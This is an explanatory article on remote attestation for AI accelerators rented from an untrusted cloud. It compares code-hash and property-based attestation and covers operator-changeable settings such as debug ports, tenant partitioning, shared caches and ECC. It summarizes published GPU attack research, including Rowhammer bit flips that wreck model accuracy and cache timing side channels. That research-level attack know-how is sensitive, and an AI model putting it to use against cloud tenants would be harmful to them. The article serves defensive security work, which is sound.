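# Attesting the Security Settings of AI Accelerators: Property-Based Attestation in an Untrusted Cloud

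## What does attestation tell a cloud customer about a machine?

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a device sends signed evidence about its own state to a distant party, who then decides whether to trust the device. Cloud customers use it because they run their work on machines that they never see and that somebody else controls. Suppose a company wants to run an AI model it has trained on a rented accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The company has uploaded the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) in encrypted form and kept the decryption key. The accelerator can't run the model without the key, but releasing the key may let whoever controls the machine copy the model. The company has to decide whether to release the key based on little more than the evidence the machine sends back.

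Arrangements of this kind already exist in published designs and in products. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a manufacturer's service that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to one, only after the receiving device passes attestation. The chip designer NVIDIA publishes a similar reference architecture, in which the model arrives encrypted and the workload can read the weights inside its protected memory only after a key-release service checks the machine's evidence.

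People who send prompts to the model may want the same evidence, since their prompts pass through the same machine. Outside monitors may want it too. Gloria Z (2026) argues in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that an auditor enforcing limits on AI development could run much the same check that a chat user's software runs before it opens a session.

### The rented machine and its operator

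An accelerator has many compute cores, which do the arithmetic, and two kinds of memory. Caches are small, fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data. Device memory is larger and slower, and holds the model's weights while the model runs. The vendor's firmware, low-level software that runs on small control processors inside the chip, starts the device and shares out its resources. On some designs, part of the firmware acts as a security monitor, which has the highest privileges on the device, keeps customers apart from one another and produces the attestation reports. The programs that customers run on an accelerator are called kernels, but they are unrelated to an operating system's kernel.

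The accelerator depends on a host computer. In the simple model from *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing* (Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues, 2022), a program on the host reserves memory on the accelerator, copies data and commands to it, starts the computation and receives the results. The program does this through a driver, the host software that controls the device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examined the protection scheme of NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that many data centers use for AI, and found that the driver also delivers some of the chip's firmware every time the chip starts.

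In an ordinary cloud, the operator, the company that owns and runs the machines, has full control of the host. Its hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines, can read each one's memory. Its administrators can also reach the H100's control registers and device memory over PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. A customer who releases a model key there in effect gives the operator the model.

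Few customers think their cloud provider would steal from them, but they have reason to treat even an honest provider as a possible attacker, because they cannot tell from outside when something has gone wrong there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) assumes that attackers control everything outside the protected part of the machine, and points out that a break-in or a dishonest employee would be enough to make this true. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind many attestation standards, adds the case of a state that compels a provider to install compromised software.

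A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the operator's software cannot read or change. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a TEE keeps its memory out of reach even of the operating system's kernel, disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, and can produce a signed proof of the code it runs. For an AI workload, the protected area has to cover both the host's processor and the accelerator, because the weights travel from one to the other. On NVIDIA's current systems, the customer's software runs on the host in a confidential virtual machine, which the hypervisor can start but not read, and a special GPU mode protects the workload on the accelerator. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that together they protect weights, prompts and generated text on the processor, on the PCIe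 link, in GPU memory and on the links between GPUs.

Encryption provides only part of that protection. The cores have to compute on plain numbers, so the weights sit unencrypted in the H100's device memory, where a barrier blocks access from the host. Gu and colleagues tested a neighbouring part of that barrier, around the control registers. They used a program that imitates a hostile host and reads the GPU's whole 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned actual values. With the protected mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned error codes, but 1,042 locations still returned actual values. NVIDIA does not document what those locations do, and the researchers called on the company to explain them. The barrier also has limits by design. It cannot stop the operator from switching the machine off, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes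 an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the wiring inside.

This protection helps the company that holds the key only if the machine actually provides it. An operator could rent out an H100 with its protected mode off, or software that imitates an H100, and the weights would still decrypt.

### From challenge to key release

Attestation relies on hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A device can therefore identify a large piece of firmware with a few dozen bytes. A hash that the device records so it can report it later is called a measurement. The device signs the measurement with a private key that never leaves it, and anyone who holds the matching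 public key can check that the measurement came from that device.

Attestation depends on the private key and on whatever code takes the first measurement. They form the root of trust, the hardware and first code on a device that the customer has to trust without a check. According to Gu and colleagues' reconstruction of the H100, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into fuses on the chip during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports.

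A signature alone shows only that some key signed some hash, as Gloria Z remarks. To check that the key belongs to a genuine GPU, the company uses certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a public key. The H100 has a chain of five. The chip's identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, and an NVIDIA authority signs the certificate for the identity key. Two more certificates connect these to NVIDIA's root certificate, which NVIDIA signs itself. Anyone who trusts the root certificate can check the rest of the chain.

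The operator carries all messages between the company and the machine, so it could still record a valid report, change the firmware, and then present the old report again. To prevent such a replay, the company sends a new random number, called a nonce or challenge, which the device must include in what it signs, so an old report will contain the wrong number.

An exchange for the company's model runs roughly as follows. The steps combine the key-release design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic with the checks that Gu and colleagues observed on the H100.

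1. The company's program, running in the protected part of the rented machine, opens an encrypted connection to the company's key service. The key service replies with a fresh challenge.
2. The host's processor and the GPU each produce a signed report that contains measurements and the challenge. The processor's report also covers a temporary public key that the program has just generated.
3. The company's checking software follows the certificates up to each vendor's root and asks the vendor's online service whether it has revoked any of them. For the GPU it uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot slip in a false one.
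4. It checks the signatures on the reports and compares the challenge with the one that went out.
5. It reads the versions of the GPU's driver and firmware from the report, fetches NVIDIA's signed list of reference values (known good measurements) for those versions, and compares them with the report's measurement records, of which the H100 has 64.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The program decrypts it, and then the weights, inside the protected area.

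The temporary key prevents the operator from letting a genuine report through and then taking the model key from the reply. Only the program in the protected area holds the private half of the temporary key, so an operator who intercepts the reply cannot decrypt it.

Real deployments differ in who checks the GPU's attestation and where the key service runs. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a flow for NVIDIA's GPUs in which software inside the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a challenge and checks the answer locally. A remote customer then has to attest the virtual machine first, since its software did the checking. A key service in the same cloud is the most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over the company's administrator account there could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without any attestation. Running the service on the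 company's own machine avoids this, but the company then has to build the checks itself and get them right.

Birkholz and colleagues note that a valid response to a challenge shows that the device signed the evidence after the challenge went out, but not when it took the measurements, which may date from the last start-up. The machine's state can also change immediately after the device signs.

### Who plays which part

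The field takes its standard vocabulary from RFC 9334, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz and colleagues. The *attester* is the device whose state is in question, here the rented machine, and it produces *evidence*. The *verifier* is the party or service that checks the evidence against a policy. The *relying party* acts on the verifier's result. In the running example, it is the key service, which releases or withholds the key. An *endorser*, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to produce sound evidence, for instance by certifying the device's key. A *reference value provider*, also often the manufacturer, supplies the known good values.

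One organization can hold several of these roles. The company may run its own verifier next to its key service or rely on somebody else's. If the verifier is separate, the key service can forward the evidence to it and wait for an answer, which the RFC compares to an employer's background check. Or the machine can get a signed result from the verifier in advance and show it to anyone who asks, like a passport. Either arrangement is useful only if somebody acts on the result. The Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs attestations where nobody looks.

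For the H100, NVIDIA certifies the device keys, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports whether a certificate has been revoked. A customer who uses attestation to avoid trusting the operator therefore shifts much of that trust to the vendor. This is usually an improvement, because the vendor does not run the data center and would have to collude with the operator to cheat. The benefit is smaller when the cloud provider designs its own chips, which the Trusted Computing Group notes is increasingly common.

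### Refusing bad code and recording what ran

The measurements rely on two start-up mechanisms with similar names. Under secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next stage before running it, and stops if the signature is missing or wrong. The H100 needs this because some of its firmware comes from the driver through untrusted host memory. A processor on the GPU verifies NVIDIA's signature on the first firmware image from the driver, and that image then verifies the next.

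Secure boot keeps the operator from installing its own firmware. By itself, though, it gives a remote customer no evidence to check, and an outdated version with a known flaw may still carry a valid signature. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues similarly note that secure boot in an earlier design for protecting GPU servers ensured that a machine loaded a signed operating system, but not that the system was free of vulnerabilities.

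Measured boot, by contrast, runs every stage, whatever its hash. Each stage hashes the next one and records the result before running it. In the RFC's example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. To stop the bootloader from altering the record about itself, many machines keep these records in platform configuration registers (PCRs), which software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice. A tampered bootloader would still run, but its measurement would already be on record, and the company would see the mismatch and withhold its key. Designers often use both mechanisms, so that the device rejects unsigned firmware and the customer can still reject a signed version it does not want.

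### Which software, and with which settings

If every firmware measurement matches, the company knows which firmware the accelerator runs but not how that firmware is configured, and on an accelerator the configuration can make a large difference. Dhar and colleagues stress how configurable these devices are: an operator can push new settings to the firmware, change the size of the partitions that separate customers, or on some designs switch a cache from private to shared. These changes leave the firmware and its hash the same. A debug port, an interface through which engineers can inspect or control a chip's internal state, may also be open or closed under identical firmware.

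Attestation can cover more than software. RFC 9334 allows evidence to include configuration data as well as measurements, and lets a verifier test whether a value lies in a range or belongs to a set, though most products test only for an exact match. Some of the H100's measurement records may cover configuration too, but as hashes, which the verifier can only compare with other hashes. Code-hash attestation reports measurements of software, which the verifier compares with known good values, while property-based attestation reports that a device has stated security properties, whichever software or configuration provides them. For example, it might report that the device's debug port is disabled, or that its cache is partitioned so that one customer's activity cannot affect or reveal another's. The company with the key cares about the firmware's identity mainly because it hopes to infer such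 properties from it, but the inference holds only if the firmware fixes the settings or the evidence includes them.

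## Why can a matching code hash fail to answer the customer's question?

The case against relying on code hashes goes back to 2004 and originally concerned personal computers. The Trusted Computing Group had recently published specifications for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small tamper-resistant chip that holds a machine's PCRs and signs their contents on request. With a TPM in every PC, a company that sold films online could check what software a buyer was running before delivering a film.

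Several researchers welcomed the chip but doubted that it should report hashes. In May 2004, Poritz, Schunter and colleagues proposed in *Property Attestation*, a report from IBM's Zurich laboratory, that machines attest security properties instead of hashes. They called the usual procedure "binary attestation", after the binary program files whose hashes it collects. In September, Sadeghi and Stüble made a similar proposal and many of the same complaints in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*.

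### What the critics objected to

Code-hash attestation requires the verifier to know the hash of every version of every component it would accept. Poritz and colleagues add that the verifier may also need to know which combinations are acceptable. Sadeghi and Stüble describe a seller of digital content who would have to study every operating system at every patch level before trusting customers' PCs. No seller can do that in practice, so Sadeghi and Stüble expected sellers to approve a few mainstream configurations and turn everyone else away.

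That would hurt suppliers whose products were just as secure. A PC running Linux might protect a film as well as one running Windows, but it will fail the check if the seller has never examined Linux. According to Poritz and colleagues, this could happen even to a product that was more secure than the approved one. Sadeghi and Stüble also worried that large software vendors and content providers might agree to shut out a rival operating system.

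Updates cause a different problem, because every patch changes a program's hash so that it no longer matches the stored value. The effect is worst for sealed data, which is encrypted so that the TPM will release it only while the PCRs hold particular values. A routine security patch changes those values, and the owner can no longer open the data. Restoring a backup onto a second computer can fail for the same reason, even if that computer meets all the same requirements. *Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out the perverse result that users may have to put off patches to keep passing attestation.

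The last complaint was that a PC has to reveal everything it runs so that the verifier can check the hashes, and anyone who sees the report learns which known flaws to try. Poritz and colleagues were more concerned with privacy. The TPM's designers had included a protocol that proves a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is, but a full list of someone's software may well identify them anyway.

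In *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, Sfyrakis and Gross (2020) still list disclosure, the variety of software and the difficulty of updates as the method's weaknesses.

### How many combinations?

A small example shows how quickly the verifier's list can grow. Suppose a machine loads five components when it starts, and the customer would be content with any of four versions of each. The number of acceptable machines is then

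4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4^5 = 1,024.

The same customer may care about only three properties, for example that the debug port is disabled, that the cache is partitioned and that the operator cannot read the device's memory. A report with a yes or no for each has only 2^3 = 8 possible forms, and the customer accepts one of them. If each supplier releases one more acceptable version, the number of acceptable machines rises to 5^5 = 3,125, while the customer still has three properties to check.

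Patches can produce this many binaries from a single program. Haldar and colleagues observe that users may install any subset of the available patches, which leads to an "exponential blowup" in possible binaries. Ten independent patches give 2^10 = 1,024 versions, even if installation order doesn't matter.

The count overstates the work in one respect. In the TPM scheme that Poritz and colleagues describe, the machine also keeps a log of the components it has measured. The verifier can detect an altered log by recomputing the PCR values from it, and can then look up each component separately, which requires only 5 × 4 = 20 hashes. Linux machines can work this way today. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a log in which each entry holds a file's path and hash. The verifier judges each entry separately, and can reject a library version with a known severe flaw without listing every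 machine that might contain it.

All 1,024 combinations have to be considered again if the verifier sees only a final PCR value, because that value depends on all five components together. The same is true if the components affect one another's security. For example, a driver might be safe with one firmware version and unsafe with another. The verifier can then use twenty hashes to identify exactly which parts a machine has, but somebody still has to work out which of the combinations are safe.

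### A program's identity and its behavior

Poritz et al. and Sadeghi and Stüble wanted the verifier to ask about properties directly. Sadeghi and Stüble informally define a property as "a quantity that describes an aspect of the behavior of that platform" in relation to some requirement, such as a security requirement. Their examples include built-in measures that conform to privacy law and strict separation between processes. Many configurations can provide the same property, and the verifier does not need to know which one the platform uses.

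The definition is loose. The paper that proposes it leaves aside how to evaluate a property, and concedes that working out which properties a configuration enforces is "difficult, if not impossible" in practice. Some of the properties that Poritz and colleagues had in mind are even harder to establish. For example, no measurement at start-up could show that a server farm has a high probability of being available around the clock. A disabled debug port is far easier to check, because it is a fact about one piece of hardware and the device's firmware may be able to read it from a register.

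Haldar and colleagues write that attestation "simply certifies what exact executable is running". A verifier who wants to know whether a program on a distant machine obeys a security policy learns only that the program is, for example, Outlook 5.1. The verifier must infer the rest from the vendor's claim that this executable behaves well, and the hash would still match if the program had a serious bug.

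Current products have the same limit. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on AMD's protection for confidential virtual machines, says that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior." It warns that the hardware will accurately report the measurement of an image that contains a backdoor, with no sign that anything is wrong.

Haldar and colleagues' remedy, semantic remote attestation, moved the checking onto the distant machine. They used a virtual machine like Java's, a program that runs other programs written in a portable code (the cloud's virtual machines imitate whole computers). The virtual machine can inspect a program beforehand or watch it as it runs, because the portable code keeps a good deal of information about the program's structure and the program runs entirely under the virtual machine's control. The party requesting the check sends the checking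 code, and the virtual machine runs it and returns a signed result.

The researchers built two examples. In a file-sharing network, the checker watched each program's outgoing messages to make sure that it announced only its own network address and offered only files its machine had, since false messages about either can direct a flood of traffic at a victim. An exchange of 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds whether or not the checker was running. In the other example, a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers, the server tested the speed and arithmetic accuracy of each volunteer's machine before deciding what work to send it. Neither example ran on trusted hardware, which the researchers did not have at the time.

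In a Stanford blog post, *Semantic Remote Attestation*, Stefan Bechtold (2005) doubted that such a virtual machine could supply everything a verifier might want to know, and noted that the method works only for Java and similar languages. In a companion post, *Property-based Remote Attestation*, Bechtold judged Sadeghi and Stüble's approach easier to build and more widely useful. In that approach, a trusted third party certifies that a given configuration has a given property. The language limit excludes an accelerator's firmware, which is native code compiled for one particular processor. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that native code has too little high-level structure for their kind of analysis.

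The design by Haldar and colleagues is still relevant to accelerators because it has a trusted component on the device examine the device's state and sign a statement about what it found. A security monitor does roughly the same when it reports that a debug port is closed. The remote party has to trust the component that makes the report, so Haldar and colleagues kept ordinary hash attestation for the virtual machine, its standard libraries and everything beneath them, since a tampered virtual machine could sign false answers. Poritz and colleagues proposed a similar design, in which a trusted intermediary translates hashes into properties and proves its own integrity by code hash. This is manageable because they expected the intermediary to exist in only a few approved versions. Both proposals still rely on code hashes, but only for a small part of the system that rarely changes.

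### The objections on a rented accelerator

Poritz and colleagues acknowledge that code hashes can be practical and efficient where machines have a stable configuration, such as in a company network where every managed device has the same configuration or one of a handful. They add that privacy and openness may not be problems there.

Accelerator firmware looks much like their example. With NVIDIA's list of reference values for the H100, the customer does not need to analyze hundreds of combinations. The customer also chooses much of the software in the confidential virtual machine and can compute its hashes before uploading anything. Updates are less of a threat too. The company in the running example keeps its model key in a key service instead of sealing it to particular PCR values, so when the operator installs new firmware, the company may have to change its release policy but does not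 lose its key. The objection about the number of combinations becomes somewhat stronger if a customer's work might run on accelerators from several vendors, each with its own firmware and list of values.

In the cloud, the roles behind the worries about privacy and exclusion are mostly reversed. In 2004, critics feared that the owner of a PC would have to reveal its contents to a powerful company. Now the customer requests the evidence, and the operator's machine has to provide it. Poritz and colleagues briefly consider a similar case, in which a business proves the properties of its machines to a consumer, who decides privately whether they are good enough. But in the protocol they work out in detail, a business checks a consumer. Some of the old complaints still apply. A report that gives exact firmware versions can help an attacker, and a key service that accepts only one vendor's hashes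 excludes a rival's equally secure chip, although the customer wrote that policy and can change it.

A matching hash is weaker evidence of behavior for closed firmware than for most software. Imamura explains that if a program is open source and anyone can reproduce its build exactly, a verifier can compute the reference value itself. It can do nearly as well if the finished program file is public. When the program is secret, the developer supplies only a hash, and the verifier can confirm only that something with that hash is running. When the security firm CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs, one limitation it found was that they include firmware components that nobody outside the vendor can verify.

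Property-based attestation does not remove this difficulty. If the same closed firmware reads the state of the debug port and signs the result, the customer has to trust the firmware to read it correctly and the vendor to have built a port that really closes. The customer still learns something about the particular machine it is renting, which a list of good firmware hashes cannot provide.

Approved firmware can still run with unsafe settings, which is the best reason for wanting property reports from an accelerator. A similar problem exists with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors that runs a program inside a protected area called an enclave, in either production mode or debug mode. Intel's *Video Series* on SGX explains that debug-mode enclaves are not secure, because a developer can attach a debugger to one, examine its state and step through its code. According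 to an Intel white paper, the processor leaves the bit that selects debug mode out of the measurement, so the two kinds of enclave can have identical hashes. A key service that compared only the hash could release a model key to an enclave that the operator can read. Intel's reports show the debug bit in a separate field, so a careful verifier already checks a security property along with the code hash.

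Sadeghi and Stüble already noted in 2004 that even if a machine's trusted core had passed the most demanding level of formal security evaluation, its properties would still depend on the policy set on that machine. This was a minor issue on a PC, because the owner usually chose the settings and the critics were mainly trying to protect the owner, but on a rented accelerator the untrusted operator may choose them. Dhar and colleagues therefore require measured boot to cover a device's configuration as well as its firmware before the customer sends any secrets.

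### Hashing the settings as well

A defender of code hashes could reply that the settings can be hashed too. Poritz and colleagues mention in passing that a machine's chain of measurements can extend to its applications' configuration files.

Products already do this. Imamura describes one example, Confidential Containers, which runs packaged applications inside a confidential virtual machine. A policy file lists the hashes of the container images that may run. When the virtual machine starts, the host supplies a hash of this policy, and the processor includes it in the attestation report. Software inside the virtual machine refuses any policy that does not match the hash. The remote verifier compares the hash with that of the policy it expects, so it will detect if the untrusted host substitutes another policy.

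This partly answers the main objection. If the measurement had covered the SGX debug bit, a debug enclave and a production enclave would have had different hashes, so comparing the hashes would have distinguished them. The container policy also suits this method, because the customer knows exactly which file to expect and has no reason to accept any other.

Comparing hashes works less well for many device settings. Suppose an accelerator has ten on/off settings and records a single hash of all ten. The customer requires particular values for three of them and has no preference about the other seven. Those seven have 2^7 = 128 possible combinations, each with its own hash, and the customer would accept any of them. If the hash also covers the firmware, and the customer accepts four firmware versions, the list of reference values grows to 512. Settings therefore multiply the number of reference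 values, just as software versions do.

A mismatch is also hard to interpret. The operator might have opened the debug port or only changed a power limit, and the customer can't tell which from the new hash. The customer can withhold its key after every mismatch, which is safe but rules out many harmless machines, or it can ask the operator what changed, which means relying on the operator's word when attestation is meant to make that unnecessary.

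A program can compute the list of 512 hashes almost instantly, but the customer must first know exactly how the device lays out its settings in memory and what each one does, and vendors may not publish either. Numerical settings can make the list far longer, since a single 32-bit field can hold more than four billion values. In the design by Dhar and colleagues, the verifier uses a manifest that comes with the customer's job to check the combined attestation report. The manifest might request eight cores and 32 gigabytes of memory on an AI accelerator. A single reference hash would work if the operator provided exactly 32 gigabytes, but a customer who would accept 32 or more would need a separate one for every size the operator might choose.

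The device could instead record a separate hash for each setting, so that the customer can check three and ignore seven. But an on/off setting has only two possible hashes, so anyone who knows the format can compute both and see which one the device reported. Imamura makes the general point that a hash conceals its input only if the input is hard to guess. Hashing an on/off setting by itself therefore reveals its value, which makes it nearly the same as reporting a property. It would be simpler for the device to put the plain value in the signed report.

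Attestation evidence covers only what somebody chose to measure. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz et al., 2025) found this to be a practical weakness of confidential virtual machines. The machines' start-up measurements can include the kernel and some configuration, in the form of kernel options, but typically miss the firewall rules and access-control policies that the system applies after it starts. A tenant who depends on those rules could find that every hash in the report matches and still not know whether the firewall was on.

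## What can an operator change on an accelerator without changing its code?

Which settings are worth attesting depends on who can access them. In a 2022 preprint, Dhar and colleagues from Huawei's Zurich research center and ETH Zürich set out a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls and what the customer still trusts. They kept most of this model when they revised the design for ACSAC, a security conference, in 2024.

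The researchers assume that the attacker is the operator, or anybody who has taken over the operator's systems. This attacker controls the host's operating system and hypervisor, the network between machines, and the management software that assigns machines to customers. The attacker can also tamper with the hardware, such as by plugging in rogue devices or probing the wires that carry data between chips. Because the attacker also controls the motherboard's start-up firmware, the researchers don't rely on the encryption built into PCIe, and have the protected areas encrypt their own traffic.

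The customer still trusts the chip's vendor, the chip's root of trust, and the device's firmware once its measurement has passed a check. Customers who share a chip, called tenants, do not trust one another. A hostile operator can also be a tenant by running its own program on a share of the machine. The threat model excludes denial of service, malicious circuits hidden in the chip, and side channels, which leak information through indirect signs such as timing.

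Dhar and colleagues chose property-based attestation because a hostile operator can push harmful settings to programmable accelerators. For example, the 2024 version of their paper describes an operator mapping several tenants to the same memory, or disabling protection during a sensitive computation. The preprint's sample description of an accelerator has seven yes-or-no entries, which cover debugging, the isolation of cores and memory, private and shared caches, and protection against Rowhammer, a kind of memory error. The 2024 version omits this list, but its design still calls for an accelerator's signed report to include its configuration.

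Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for TEEs on accelerators in *SoK* (2026). They write that such a design must secure the hardware status of the processor and the accelerator as well as the customer's data and code. They found that most of the attestation schemes lacked support they considered essential for a correct result.

### Debug and communication ports

A debug port has to reach almost everything on a chip to be useful to engineers. *Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) describes the debug system of the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller that is far simpler than an AI accelerator. Its debug architecture comes from Arm, whose processor designs are in many other chips. Each core has an access port that, when enabled, can reach memory and peripherals and control the processor. If a comparable port were open on an accelerator, an operator could copy a model's weights after the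 device had decrypted them. If the port also reached the security monitor, the operator might be able to change what the monitor reports.

However, "debugging is off" can mean several things. On the RP2350, another port stays accessible after processor debugging is disabled. It can reset the chip and control its power but cannot read memory. The chip also separates secure code and data from the rest, and a debugger without secure access is bound by the same separation as ordinary software. A yes or no in a report is therefore useful only if the vendor states which kinds of access it covers.

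The operator's software often affects the port's state. In *ACAI* (2023), a design that extends Arm's protection for confidential virtual machines to accelerators, the hypervisor normally resets the accelerator, which disables its debug settings. A hostile hypervisor could skip this reset, so a trusted monitor on the host resets the device again and requests an attestation report before attaching it to the customer's virtual machine.

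In ACAI, an accelerator's starting state is safe if the firmware is correct, debugging is off, and any communication ports other than PCIe are disabled. ACAI protects the PCIe path between the host and the accelerator, so data that left through another port would bypass this protection, even if the debug port were closed.

### Sharing a chip between tenants

An accelerator may have more capacity than one customer needs, so operators divide it among customers, either in time or in space. A customer's exposure differs a good deal between the two.

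With time-slicing, tenants take turns using the whole chip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes schedulers for NVIDIA GPUs that give each tenant 250 milliseconds at a time by default. One tenant's data can stay in device memory while another tenant's program runs, and two tenants' data may be side by side in the same memory bank, a block of rows inside a memory chip.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in space, giving each tenant an instance with its own share of the memory. The memory is split along the channels that connect the GPU to its memory chips, so two tenants' data never share a bank. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's confidential computing mode assigns one or more whole GPUs to a single confidential virtual machine.

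The operator normally makes these choices. The resizable partitions that Dhar and colleagues warn of include MIG instances on NVIDIA's A100 and H100. If a partition is too small, the customer gets less than it paid for, but no data is exposed. It is more serious if the customer expects its own instance and instead takes turns on one with other customers.

A partition protects a tenant only if the hardware enforces it. *Composite Enclaves* (2020) shows how enforcement can depend on instructions from outside the accelerator. It adds isolation to a 4,096-core accelerator whose cores work in clusters of eight. Each cluster gets a four-entry table that defines which memory its cores may use. Only one core in the cluster can write to the table, but the table restricts all eight. The firmware that fills in the tables (143 lines of assembly and 73 lines of C) takes their contents from the host.

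A customer could read that firmware in an afternoon, but its hash would be the same whatever the host requested. The customer would learn that the firmware fills in tables correctly, but not whether this host requested separate or overlapping regions for two tenants. Reporting every table entry would be inconvenient, because the chip has 2,048 of them (4,096 ÷ 8 = 512 clusters, with four entries each) and the customer wants to know only that no other tenant can reach its memory.

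In the design Dhar and colleagues built for Huawei's Ascend accelerator, the operator divides the cores into groups at start-up, but a security monitor on the device checks that a group is free before assigning it to a job. The monitor keeps a table of which cores belong to which job. One hardware filter uses the table to block messages between different jobs' cores, because another job might otherwise intercept or forge the intermediate results that pass from core to core. A second filter checks every access to device memory so that another job can't read the weights directly.

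Isolation also has to last after a job ends. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which data left in GPU memory revealed rendered images and the outputs of machine-learning models. The Ascend design therefore overwrites a job's memory with zeros before anyone else can use it. A customer who checks only that its memory is isolated while the job runs could miss a failure to clear it afterwards.

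In simulations by Dhar and colleagues, the filters and encryption slowed inference (running a trained model) by at most about 4% for the image models tested, and clearing the memory took between 2 and 8 milliseconds. The slowdown reached almost 15% in a test designed only to load the memory system. An operator who rents out thousands of chips may notice even a few percent, so an honest operator can also have a reason to leave a protection off.

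### Private and shared caches

A cache can leak information about a program to another program that cannot read its data. On NVIDIA GPUs, each group of cores has a small first-level cache, and all the groups share a larger second-level cache. According to measurements that Lin and colleagues cite for the RTX 3090, a consumer GPU, a read takes about 20 nanoseconds from the first level, 100 from the second and 300 from device memory. A program can measure these differences. If its own data has become slow to read, another program may have pushed that data out of the shared cache, and the pattern of the delays can reveal something about what the other program is doing.

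Studies have recovered pixels and model parameters from GPUs through hardware side channels, as Lin and colleagues report in their 2026 review of the field. One work they cite, *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023) by Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, covers machines with several GPUs, so a customer may also have to consider neighbors on other chips. A company that rents an accelerator to run its model wants to keep the parameters secret, but an attacker who recovers some of them is still far from copying the entire model.

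The vendor fixes most of a chip's cache layout at the design stage. Dhar and colleagues warn of a switch from private to shared cache, citing a 2011 paper on reconfigurable logic (chips whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture). That paper is good evidence that the setting exists on such chips, but weaker evidence that an operator can change it on a current GPU. On a current GPU, the operator's main choice is whether to let another tenant use the chip.

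The preprint's sample description lists private caches, no shared cache, and no shared-cache isolation. The lack of isolation is harmless because the accelerator has no shared cache to isolate. A customer's policy should therefore check the two shared-cache properties together and accept a device that either has no shared cache or partitions the one it has, because requiring every protection would reject a safe device.

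Dhar and colleagues excluded side channels from their threat model, so their design is not guaranteed to stop these leaks. A customer worried about them can still use the cache entries to choose a suitable device, though partitioning does not prevent every leak.

### Memory errors caused by a neighbor

Device memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can drain charge from neighboring rows until a bit there changes. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program alter data that it has no permission to write. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computer memory for about a decade before anyone showed it on a discrete GPU.

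In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues produced eight such errors on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also offer, with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They then ran five image-recognition models on the card while a second program took turns with them. The worst errors changed a single bit in one of a model's weights and cut average accuracy from about 71% to about 0.1%. Two of the four errors they tried had almost no effect because they changed less significant bits. A customer might not recognize the damage as an attack, since a model can suddenly give bad answers for many other reasons.

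The main setting that protects against this is error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits that let the memory system detect and repair errors. The experiment assumed that ECC was off, which was realistic because systems with such cards disable it by default, and Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers turn it off in their virtual machines. Somebody might want it off because it slows programs and uses memory. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and it takes up about 6.5% of the memory.

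NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to enable ECC. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company saying the risk depends on "DRAM device, platform, design specification, and system settings" (DRAM is the kind of memory chip involved). Besides the card in the experiment, the advice covered many other workstation and data-center GPUs from several generations, including Hopper, the H100's generation, and its successor, Blackwell (TechSpot, *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*). At that point a customer could reasonably have asked for a report with a single entry showing whether ECC was on.

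The 2026 results make that entry less reassuring. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues compare the errors per gigabyte that successive attacks caused on the A6000. The first attack caused 16, three later ones caused 18, 45 and 758, and their new one caused 114,488. On three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, the new attack caused between about 73,000 and 378,000. These counts are with ECC off, but with so many errors, some fall close enough together to defeat the correction.

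The ECC on these cards can correct one wrong bit in a small group and detect two. With three wrong bits, it may correct the group wrongly and pass on bad data as good. Across the four cards, the researchers found 387 groups of 16 bytes with two errors and two groups with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double errors and both triple errors. On the A6000 with ECC enabled, the researchers caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. They also used the errors to give an ordinary program administrator rights on the host.

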